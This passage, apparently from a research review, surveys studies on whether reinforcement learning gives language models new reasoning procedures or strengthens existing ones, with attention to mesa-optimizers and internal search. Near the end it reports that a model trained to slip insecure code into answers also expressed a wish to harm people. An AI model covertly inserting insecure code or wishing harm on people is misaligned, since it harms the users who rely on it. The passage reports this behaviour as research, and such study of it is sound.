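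The formula also doesn't specify how the network computes its answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that sampling from the pretrained model and filtering the results can approximate the same kind of target without any training. In the example with β = 0.1, a program could keep every answer that earns the reward and one in 22,000 of the others. This search happens outside the network, as it does when keeping the best of 256 samples. A trained network that gives the same answers could have learned to search internally, or it could just be more likely to start in the right way.

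### Sampling and short training

Training may stop far short of this optimum, partly because it can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces. With eight samples per prompt, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of samples appears in about one prompt in 125. A behaviour that occurs in one sample in a billion appears in about one prompt in 125 million, which is effectively never.

Even after a rare behaviour appears, its probability grows slowly at first. Suppose only one behaviour earns reward, and a single adjustable number sets its log odds. Expected reward then rises with that number at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's current probability. The rate is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. If training always moves the number in proportion to this rate, about nine tenths of the training from 0.1% to 50% happens before the behaviour reaches 1%. A behaviour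 that starts at 10% reaches 50% with about 1/75 as much training as one that starts at 0.1%.

GRPO partly compensates for this by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the answers succeed. But, as in the cube experiments, a group whose answers all get the same reward contributes nothing.

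Groups of answers with no variation in reward are common. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained ten open models on mathematics with four answers per problem. Llama 3.1-8B initially solved 3% of its training problems, and 90% of its groups had no variation in reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 66%, but 73% of its groups had no variation, because it tended to get a given problem either always right or always wrong. Reward is most informative on problems that a model solves some of the time.

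The penalty often matters less than the length of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian result describes where training converges, and that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance. Some developers now use a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, or no penalty. If training converged, β = 0.001 would multiply the odds in the example by a number with 435 digits, and the model would give almost only the highest-scoring answers. Models trained this way keep much of their old behaviour mainly because training ends long before that point.

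### Thirteen trained numbers

If reward only has to make an existing behaviour more common, it might not have to change much in the network. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) tested how small the change could be. Its method starts from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trained correction AB, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. For a model with several billion parameters, this still means training millions of numbers.

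Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest directions in each weight matrix, meaning the two patterns of input that it amplifies most. It then generates some fixed random ways of recombining them. Training adjusts only how much of each random recombination to add:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only v₁ to vᵤ. Many matrices can share the same v values, so training can change as few as one number for the whole network.

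Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K's 7,500 short math word problems. They rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards. Training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%.

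Supervised training, in which the model learns to copy written solutions, did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues explain this by the kind of information each method supplies. A written solution contains the author's wording as well as the reasoning, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of it. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reward from the effect of the text's source, because the model didn't write the solutions it was trained to copy. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers might need fewer numbers.

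They also trained on harder problems and tested the result on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that the 7B model averaged 40.3 before this training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with all parameters trained. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance.

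Their tentative explanation is that the model already stores the knowledge needed to solve the problems, so only its style has to change. In particular, a few numbers might be enough to make it write longer answers, which often improves accuracy in mathematics.

### The baseline problem

The size of these gains is uncertain, because the paper gives two GSM8K scores for the same untrained model: 76% in the experiment on GSM8K alone and 88.2% in the comparison across six benchmarks. The developers' own *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6%, about the same as the model scored with 13 trained numbers. The 76% may be low because the untrained model often wrote correct answers in a form that the exact-match test rejected. If so, much of the improvement was in formatting.

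The six-benchmark comparison may also mix two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues took the scores for no training and full training from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Those scores are for the base version, but Morris and colleagues label their own model as the instruction-tuned version. If the label is right, the rise from 40.3 to 50.1 includes the effect of all the tuning that Qwen's developers had already done. They had trained the model on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then used GRPO.

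Independent experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this matters a great deal. They measured the untrained instruction-tuned model on the same six benchmarks, and it averaged 51.4, slightly above the 50.1 reported after training 13 numbers. Their prompts and length limits differed, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. They also trained this model with GRPO and TinyLoRA, and training up to four numbers changed its accuracy on the two main benchmarks by at most 1.2 points when it sampled its answers. Even ordinary LoRA, which trains millions of numbers, added only 2.9 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

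The base version gives better evidence that tiny updates can have large effects. Kulkarni and colleagues tested it both by sampling each word in proportion to its probability and by always taking the most probable word (greedy decoding). The table shows its accuracy on MATH-500 after GRPO.

| Trained numbers | Sampled answers | Greedy answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 64.8% |
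| 16 | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| 256 | 60.4% | 67.1% |

Reward improved the sampled answers much more than the greedy ones. Even with 256 trained parameters, the sampled answers were less accurate than the untrained model's greedy answers. So these small updates mostly made the model produce its preferred answers more reliably, which a developer could have achieved without any reward by changing the sampling rule. Ordinary LoRA, with 81 million trained parameters, went further and reached 72% accuracy on sampled answers.

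A small update can also fix a simple fault. Kulkarni and colleagues used a second method that tries different values for the trained numbers and tracks which score best. Training just two numbers this way raised the greedy GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27 points, from 41.5%. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. The method overtook GRPO's final score after 256 graded answers, not counting an initial round of trial values. This is an extreme case of a little reward having a large effect, but it is not evidence about planning.

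Other model families responded much less. With up to four trained numbers, base models from Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek gained at most 1.9 points under GRPO. This could be partly because the models solved so few of the training problems that most groups contained no useful reward. But the second method, which doesn't depend on differences within a group, also produced little improvement. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen to reach the same performance.

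The difference probably comes from pretraining. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen's base models check their work and backtrack before any reward training, which they attribute to large amounts of synthetic data in pretraining. Morris and colleagues mention another possibility, that Qwen saw problems similar to the test questions. In either case, the success of tiny updates would depend on what a particular model has already learned, so it may not carry over to other pretrained models.

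### Sparse updates and dominant directions

Reward training seems to leave most of a model's parameters effectively unchanged, even when developers let it adjust all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reward training and found that, across seven training methods, between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed effectively the same. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

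The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as the originals and had nearly identical parameters. When the researchers varied the random seed, about 60% of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The pretrained network evidently influences which parameters reward training changes.

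A sparse update can still change many parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. More than 8,000 training steps left 86% of its 671 billion parameters unchanged, but about 94 billion did change. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001, so they could have missed many tiny changes.

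Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked at the direction of the changes instead. They subtracted each weight matrix before reward training from the same matrix afterwards, and split the difference into independent directions ordered by strength. They kept only the strongest direction, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. The procedure did not work for supervised training or for distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

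This may be compatible with a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that the changes are nearly full-rank, meaning that they extend in almost every possible direction. Rank is the number of directions with any change, however weak. A matrix can change slightly in thousands of directions and strongly in one, and the strong change may account for most of the effect on test scores.

Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest direction changed in a nearly straight line during training. They measured it early and extrapolated to predict the final update. The predicted update kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and reduced the training needed by a factor of up to 2.5. Much of the later training therefore continued a change that was already under way. This fits training that gradually strengthens an existing behaviour better than training that builds a mechanism from many parts,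 though a new mechanism could also grow steadily once its parts were connected.

### From the size of an update to the mechanism

The size of an update limits how much information training can add. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models. The random matrices in TinyLoRA add no information about the task, because they are generated independently of it. So if a network with such an update searches for answers, nearly all of the search machinery must already have been in the pretrained model.

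A very small update could activate a mechanism involving millions of parameters. If a pretrained network already has good estimates of how its possible actions would turn out, strengthening their influence on its choices might take only a few bits. In terms of the selection argument, pretraining would already have done almost all the selection needed to produce a searcher.

But an equally small update could make the model write longer answers, put them in the expected format, stop repeating itself, or act more like a careful mathematician. All of these can raise test scores without any comparison of candidates inside the network. The number of trained parameters is the same in each case, so we can't infer from it which kind of change occurred.

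TinyLoRA's method gives some reason to prefer the simpler explanations. It adjusts random combinations of each matrix's strongest directions, often using the same few numbers across the whole network. Connecting a particular set of estimates to a particular decision would probably need a more precise change than a few random directions are likely to allow. A general shift towards longer or more predictable answers seems easier to produce this way. This argument is weaker for full reward training, which can find precise changes if they increase reward.

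A large update would not settle the question either. Supervised training changes most of a model's parameters, but it may do so to reproduce an author's wording. Mukherjee and colleagues think reward training changes few parameters mainly because the model learns from text close to what it already produces, and they found that the drift penalty had little effect. If they are right, reward training might leave most parameters unchanged whether it was reinforcing an existing behaviour or connecting the parts of a planner.

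None of these studies tested for search inside the network. Small updates would make such a test easier, because the models before and after training differ in so few ways. Researchers could gradually increase the trained parameters from zero and check at each stage whether the network compares possible next steps, as in the test proposed for the cube networks. If only the length and format of the model's answers changed, the reward had probably not activated a search.

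### Long agentic tasks

Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalize beyond mathematics. The training most likely to produce a mesa-optimizer involves long tasks, in which a model acts many times and receives reward at the end. The formula for the optimum still applies in principle. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole sequences of states, so training should favour each sequence according to its original probability and its reward. However, an agent controls only its own actions, so it may be unable to reach this optimum exactly if its environment is random.

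Behaviours that take several steps are harder to bring out, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a task requires an unusual choice at ten points, and the pretrained model makes each one independently 10% of the time, it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. A reward given only at the end would almost never reinforce the right sequence. Developers can avoid this by rewarding partial progress or starting with shorter tasks.

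The choices may not be independent, though. If a model usually makes all ten choices correctly once it has written a careful plan, it succeeds about as often as it plans carefully. If it plans this way in one attempt out of a hundred, reward can strengthen that behaviour, even though the task contains many difficult decisions. A pretrained model that has coherent ways of working could therefore need much less reward than one that has only the individual skills.

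As with the nine-move cubes, multiplying success rates across steps can make a small improvement look dramatic. Raising an agent's reliability from 90% to 98% per step lifts its success on a 20-step task from about 12% to 67%. This requires the odds of getting each step right to rise about fivefold, which the formula allows even when the reward advantage is small. A large jump on a benchmark of long tasks is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a planner.

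The outcome is harder to predict when training takes an agent into situations unlike anything in its pretraining data. At first, reward may strengthen existing behaviours, such as checking whether a command worked. Later, the remaining failures may involve problems for which the model rarely or never produces a good behaviour. Making existing behaviours more common would then stop helping, and training would have to add more information.

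Researchers could look for this change by training adapters of different sizes on the same long tasks. If an adapter with 13 trainable parameters still recovered most of the gain from full training, the model probably had the necessary skills from the start. If longer tasks required steadily more parameters, reward might be building something new, although the random directions in a small adapter might also have missed the right change. Researchers would also need to measure the baseline carefully, using the same prompts, tools and answer format to test the model before reinforcement learning as after it.

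## Whether reward assembles new procedures or only selects old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a language model new procedures or just makes it use old ones more often. This matters for mesa-optimizers because pretraining may supply the parts of a searcher without connecting them. If reward can only select among existing procedures, later RL will produce a searcher only where pretraining has already built one. But a world model and a few other components might be enough for RL to build a searcher if reward can also combine parts.

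### What counts as new

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so almost no answer is strictly impossible. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's accessible support as what it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within that support more common, and creates one if it adds new behaviour to it. Some rare behaviours appear with enough sampling. Others are behind what Li and Liu call a barrier, because reaching them takes a series of unlikely steps.

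By this definition, whether an ability is new depends on how many answers you sample. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers counts as new if you sample 100 answers, but not if you sample a million.

The usual measurement is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

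1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of counting as solved when k is 256.

### Giving the base model more attempts

The best-known evidence that reward only selects existing procedures comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reward training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256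 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the written reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes the tests.

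Reward training can lower pass@256 because it reinforces only the answers it samples. If it simply reweighted answers as the KL-penalty formula describes, ideal training would raise the odds of a correct answer on every problem, so pass@k should rise for every k. But if eight attempts at a problem all miss a rare solution, training that strengthens other habits can make that solution even rarer. If its probability drops from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of finding it in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%, while the single-attempt score barely changes. Yue and colleagues found that a loss of variety was part of the cause. Sampling more randomly from the reward-trained model helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

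Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the reward-trained model's answers were under the base model, using 16 answers to each of two competition problems. They used perplexity, which reflects the average improbability of each token (a word or piece of a word). The answers looked like ones the base model already tends to give. They conclude that the reasoning paths were already in the base model.

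This inference is weaker than the pass@k results, because an average over a long answer can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose the base model gives a probability of only 1% to each of ten tokens in a 2,000-token answer. If those ten tokens were certain instead, perplexity would be about 2% lower, but the whole answer would be 10²⁰ times more probable.

Yue and colleagues allow that reward might do more. Distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k throughout the range they tested, so the networks had room for better reasoning. Yue and colleagues suggest that reward training explores too little, or that it needs long interaction with an environment, and they leave open whether much longer training would overtake the base model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, ProRL, for the opposing view that prolonged reinforcement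 learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

### Combining known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of what reward could add. The researchers made up functions that transform strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a model what each function does, then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for predicting the result of applying several functions in a row.

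Yuan and colleagues report that rewarding the model on single functions didn't teach it to combine them. When training included pairs of functions, though, the model also learned to handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Training it to imitate its own successful answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the game's basic operations.

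The pass@k results depended on difficulty. In the string task of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the base model caught up with the reward-trained model on single functions when given enough attempts, and partly caught up on pairs, but the reward-trained model kept a large lead on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that findings like those of Yue and colleagues hold only on tasks that the base model already does fairly well.

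Other experiments found much less composition. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model knew how to solve each part of a chained problem, but reward training on chains of three to five parts achieved nothing unless the earlier supervised examples had included two-part chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that models given only reward training scored below 3% on strings that pass through four functions. With a supervised warm-up on compositions they reached about 40%, and reward training then raised this to about 50%. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reward training, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both.

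Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may have learned patterns of composition from its training data. If so, reward would have strengthened an existing ability to combine functions.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, separate skills, such as substituting one expression into another, from routing, which determines what intermediate result goes into what step. A model that learns from one standard solution per problem always sees a skill with the same routing, so it may never learn to separate them. Reward training samples variations and favours the ones that work. Kong and colleagues prove that, among rewarded answers, the frequency of a useful step exceeds its overall frequency by an amount proportional to

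p(1 − p)Δ.

Here p is how often the model already takes the step, and Δ is how much more often answers that include it succeed.

In their experiments, when reward training left out a skill, later practice on that skill alone didn't repair the gap, and the model needed to practice on chains that used it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on combined tasks improves single skills more than practice on single skills improves combined tasks. The structure of a combination also affects when models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models playing Countdown mastered long, lopsided expressions later than ones that split the work evenly.

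A searcher needs this kind of routing because its predictions about each action have to reach the part of the network that chooses. If the same pattern holds, teaching a model to predict outcomes and separately rewarding good choices might not connect its predictions to its choices. Training on tasks that can't be done well without using predictions to choose would be more likely to connect them.

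### A language with known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Each of the language's 20 letters can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into that letter. For example, if "b" can expand into "fe", then "fe" can contract into "b". In pretraining, the network learned to predict long chains of randomly chosen expansions and contractions, with exactly one change per line.

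In reward training, the network received a long string and had to contract it into the single letter that the string had grown from. The reward was 1 if the last line was the right letter and each line started from the previous line's result, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't check whether the changes followed the rules, so the network could have earned it with changes that broke them. But the researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step themselves.

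Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. In the easiest of five groups of problems, a solution made of single contractions just fits within this limit. Each harder group needs one more contraction, so it requires a shorter method. Reward training used only the three easiest groups.

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained network solved 10 of the 16 test problems in the easiest group, 3 in the second, 1 in the third and none in the hardest two. It failed all of its almost 33,000 attempts at the hardest two groups, so its average success rate on them was below about 1 in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After reward training, the network could solve problems from these two groups within 16 attempts.

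Reward first made the network better at single contractions. Around iteration 5,000, the network started using more shortcuts that combine several contractions, and around iteration 12,500 these overtook single contractions. For instance, if "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, the network could go directly from "bae" to a. Later it also learned to make two independent contractions in one line. It kept finding new shortcuts throughout training, but by the end most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

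### Why imitation of successes levelled off

The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy its own successful answers. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, then stopped improving while reinforcement learning continued to improve. It explored enough to produce plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules.

The two methods treat failures differently. Suppose GRPO samples G answers to a problem and n of them succeed. Let k⁺ be the number of successful answers that contain some feature, and k⁻ the number of failed answers that contain it. GRPO makes the feature more common if

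k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. If two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. GRPO therefore discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the shortcut along with the rest of the successful answer.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the network in the same direction. Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled only four answers per problem, so rejection fine-tuning could keep copying accidental features of those answers. Their formula omits the drift penalty and some other details of GRPO, but it helps explain how rewarding final answers can favour valid steps even though the steps are never checked.

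### Pretraining and a larger model

Shortcuts appeared only after suitable pretraining. In the main experiment, pretraining favoured contractions over expansions, so contractions often came several in a row. Networks pretrained on few such runs never reliably developed shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also pretrained a network on as many contractions as one of the more successful networks had seen, but with fewer in a row. It did about as badly as networks that had seen far fewer contractions. The network apparently needed practice at applying several rules in sequence, beyond knowing each one, before reward could compress them.

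They repeated the main test on logic-gate circuits with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. To keep the model from using its knowledge of logic, they replaced the gate names with arbitrary symbols. They then used supervised examples to train it to remove one gate at a time. After this training, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, out of 40 circuits in each of the four harder groups, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

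The model used some shortcuts as general operations. Reward training had required two of them, and the model applied these correctly on all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, with different variable names each time. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a similar shortcut that training had never required. But it did not use a structurally different one, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X, on any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

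These results are good evidence against the view that reward only selects complete solutions that the base model already produces. However, the length limit makes the new ability narrower than it first appears. The network learned from reward to solve the hard problems in less space, but the pretrained network might have solved them by ordinary contractions if it had been allowed a few more lines.

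### Shortcuts and search

A shortcut of this kind is closer to a learned heuristic than to search. The network goes straight from a pattern to a result without writing out the steps between. The length limit also encouraged shortcuts by penalizing long answers, but it didn't restrict what the network could compute internally before writing each token.

The network might still have searched when it chose which letters to contract. In one of the artificial languages, "gna" can contract to h, but its first two letters can also contract to r, which leaves "ra". A network could work out where each option leads before choosing, or it could have learned which option usually works, and the written steps could be the same in either case.

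To find out whether reward assembled a search, researchers could run the test proposed for the cube networks before and after reward training. If reward assembled it, the pretrained network might already estimate where several possible steps lead, but altering those estimates should change its choices only after reward training. If the network already compares the estimates before reward training, but the comparison has too little influence on the output, then pretraining built the search and reward elicited it.

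The task should also make stored shortcuts useless. For example, each prompt could contain a new set of rewriting rules, with many contractions that look useful but lead to dead ends. A network could still rely on general heuristics, such as contracting the longest string first. Researchers could measure how well such heuristics perform alone, then check whether the trained network's advantage over them increases on problems that require looking further ahead. Comparing copies of the network saved during training would show whether the parts of the search came together gradually.

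### Backtracking and verification in base models

Search can also take place in a model's written reasoning, where researchers can read it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four habits that some models show before reward training: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the answer. Models that already had these habits improved more from reinforcement learning. Other models also made large gains after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits, which suggests that the habits help cause the improvement.

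Backtracking and verification mattered most in these experiments, which used Countdown. A model that tries one combination of numbers, checks the total and tries another if it is too high is generating and evaluating candidates. Here reward seems to strengthen a form of search already present, and this may be the clearest case of earlier training making search easier to produce with later RL. But backtracking and verification are habits of reasoning that a model can learn by imitating people, and they may owe little to a world model. Countdown also states the target in the prompt, so a model can search for a solution without having any lasting objective of its own.

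### Headroom and the edge of competence

Part of the dispute disappears when researchers control how hard the problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter network on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

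On problems of the same length as in pretraining, reward improved the network's first attempts but not its pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the reward training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained network could sometimes solve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward extends a model's abilities if pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence. The gains disappear when the problems are familiar or far too hard.

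This can explain both sides' results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. Yuan and colleagues invented a task that pretraining was unlikely to have covered, and their model could already do each part of it.

A small amount of relevant pretraining data can determine whether reward training transfers a skill to a new setting. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether networks could transfer arithmetic from one setting to another, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reward training produced transfer when 1% of the pretraining data came from the new setting, but not when 0.1% or less did. With 1%, transfer extended even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

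### Knowing every part but never succeeding

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether testing the starting model can predict the gain from reward. She distinguishes knowing all the parts of a solution from sometimes producing a complete one. Her experiments use two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around to zero after nine. Each problem uses two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

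Three small language models learned to do each of two operations almost perfectly. Some versions then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. The table shows how often each version solved a new problem in one attempt, before and after the same reward training.

| Model | Combined examples | Before reward | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
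| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Without combined examples, two of the models could perform both operations but did not improve with reward, because they never produced a complete solution. This resembles the Rubik's Cube result, where training with reward achieved nothing on the 2×2 cube without pretraining. Gemma, however, did learn from reward. It had solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from.

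Another version of each model practised only the first operation by itself, then was given 300 combined examples. It almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing operations separately can therefore miss an ability that a model has in context. This complicates any attempt to check whether a pretrained model has the parts of a searcher, since a model might fail to evaluate a plan on request but do so while working on a task.

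Qu acknowledges that her results don't show that testing the parts improves predictions. Researchers may be able to learn most of what they need from the rate of complete solutions. If so, a good world model is a poor predictor of how easily later RL will produce a planner, unless the model already plans successfully on occasion.

### Skills and habits in terminal agents

Evidence from longer tasks suggests that reward mainly changes how a model uses its skills. Terminal agents are language models that work by typing commands into a computer. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter agent before and after reward training on 589 tasks. They had another model record which of 60 skills the agent used on each task.

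Skills that tended to occur together before reward training still did so afterwards (correlation 0.83). Which tasks the agent approached with similar sets of skills changed much more (correlation 0.27). Yao and colleagues conclude that reward preserved the agent's skills and reorganized how it combined them. Some of the change could be random variation, because the same agent may approach a task differently on a second attempt.

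Habits that extend over several steps, such as checking the result before finishing and avoiding commands that had already failed, predicted success better than individual skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier using only such habits identified the solved one 74% of the time after reward training, compared with 64% before. A classifier using the skills and the type of task was right about 55% of the time, little better than chance.

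Yao and colleagues then tested whether two of these habits cause success. Rewarding the agent for checking its work made it check more often but didn't improve its overall performance. Penalizing repetition did improve performance. A change in how an agent decides what to do next is closer to planning than better execution of single commands would be, but an agent can learn to avoid repeating itself without comparing the likely results of different actions.

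### Applying reward to internal states

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that a pretrained network can contain useful procedures that ordinary reward training fails to combine. They trained networks to predict behaviour in recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in a particular order, either on a simple grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings didn't include rewards or labels for where an agent was going.

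In the grid world, probes could still read an agent's current destination from the network's activity, and they became more accurate as the agent's movements made the destination clearer. The researchers then learned a simple adjustment to the network's middle layer for each destination, which turned the predictor into a policy that travels there. By applying several adjustments in the right order, they got it to complete longer tasks than any in the recordings, with a high success rate.

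Ordinary reward training couldn't find these combinations. The network received a reward only for completing the whole sequence, which it did by chance about once in a million attempts. GRPO varied the network's individual movements, but that seldom produced a new order of destinations.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second network to control the first through such adjustments. It learned from recordings, again without labels, and it switched adjustments when the agents changed destination. Reward training then selected among these adjustments, each lasting many movements, and left the original network unchanged. This method succeeded, while GRPO and every other method they tested did not succeed within a million attempts.

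In a hypothetical task with four destinations in sequence and eight options for each, choosing destinations at random succeeds on average once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts. Choosing every movement at random is far less likely to succeed.

The procedure also required pretraining to come first. When the researchers trained both networks together, the second usually failed to divide behaviour by destination, and reward training achieved almost nothing. In the Sokoban studies, reward training produced the internal structure for planning, whereas here prediction produced the ability to reach each goal and reward training taught the order in which to reach them.

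What a pretrained model can learn from a little reward depends partly on what training varies. The same network had a good chance of success when training varied its destinations, but almost none when training varied its movements. Developers would have to add this second stage deliberately, and Kobayashi and colleagues tested it only in simple environments. The resulting system also doesn't necessarily search, because its policy can select a destination directly from the network's current activity.

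## Pursuing goals without internal search

Later RL puts little pressure on a pretrained model to develop internal search if something simpler earns the same reward, even if search would be easy to develop. A language model can imitate a character who has goals or work through its options in writing. A network can act on learned heuristics, and developers can connect it to a separate program that searches. These methods already produce capable systems, though some of them contain more search than they first appear to.

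### Imitating a character with goals

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus compared language models to simulators. On this view, a model is like the laws of physics in a simulated world and has no goals itself, but the characters it produces can have them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly treats a model as a predictor that developers steer by choosing the text it continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to today's assistants. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

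A character's goals can guide a model's behaviour without the model comparing plans. Suppose the Assistant is a conscientious programmer with a failing test. The programmer would usually read the error message, open the file named in it, change the faulty line and run the test again. A model that predicts each of these actions will fix the bug, even if it never considers a second way to do so. The goal has an effect because it is part of the character and so makes some actions more probable than others. Different actions would be probable if the character were a saboteur.

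Marks and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that assistants work this way. Training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can also make it express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if the model learns what sort of character would do such a thing than if it only learns separate habits, and the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code. The network features that represent the Assistant also represent other characters in the pretraining text. In one experiment they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

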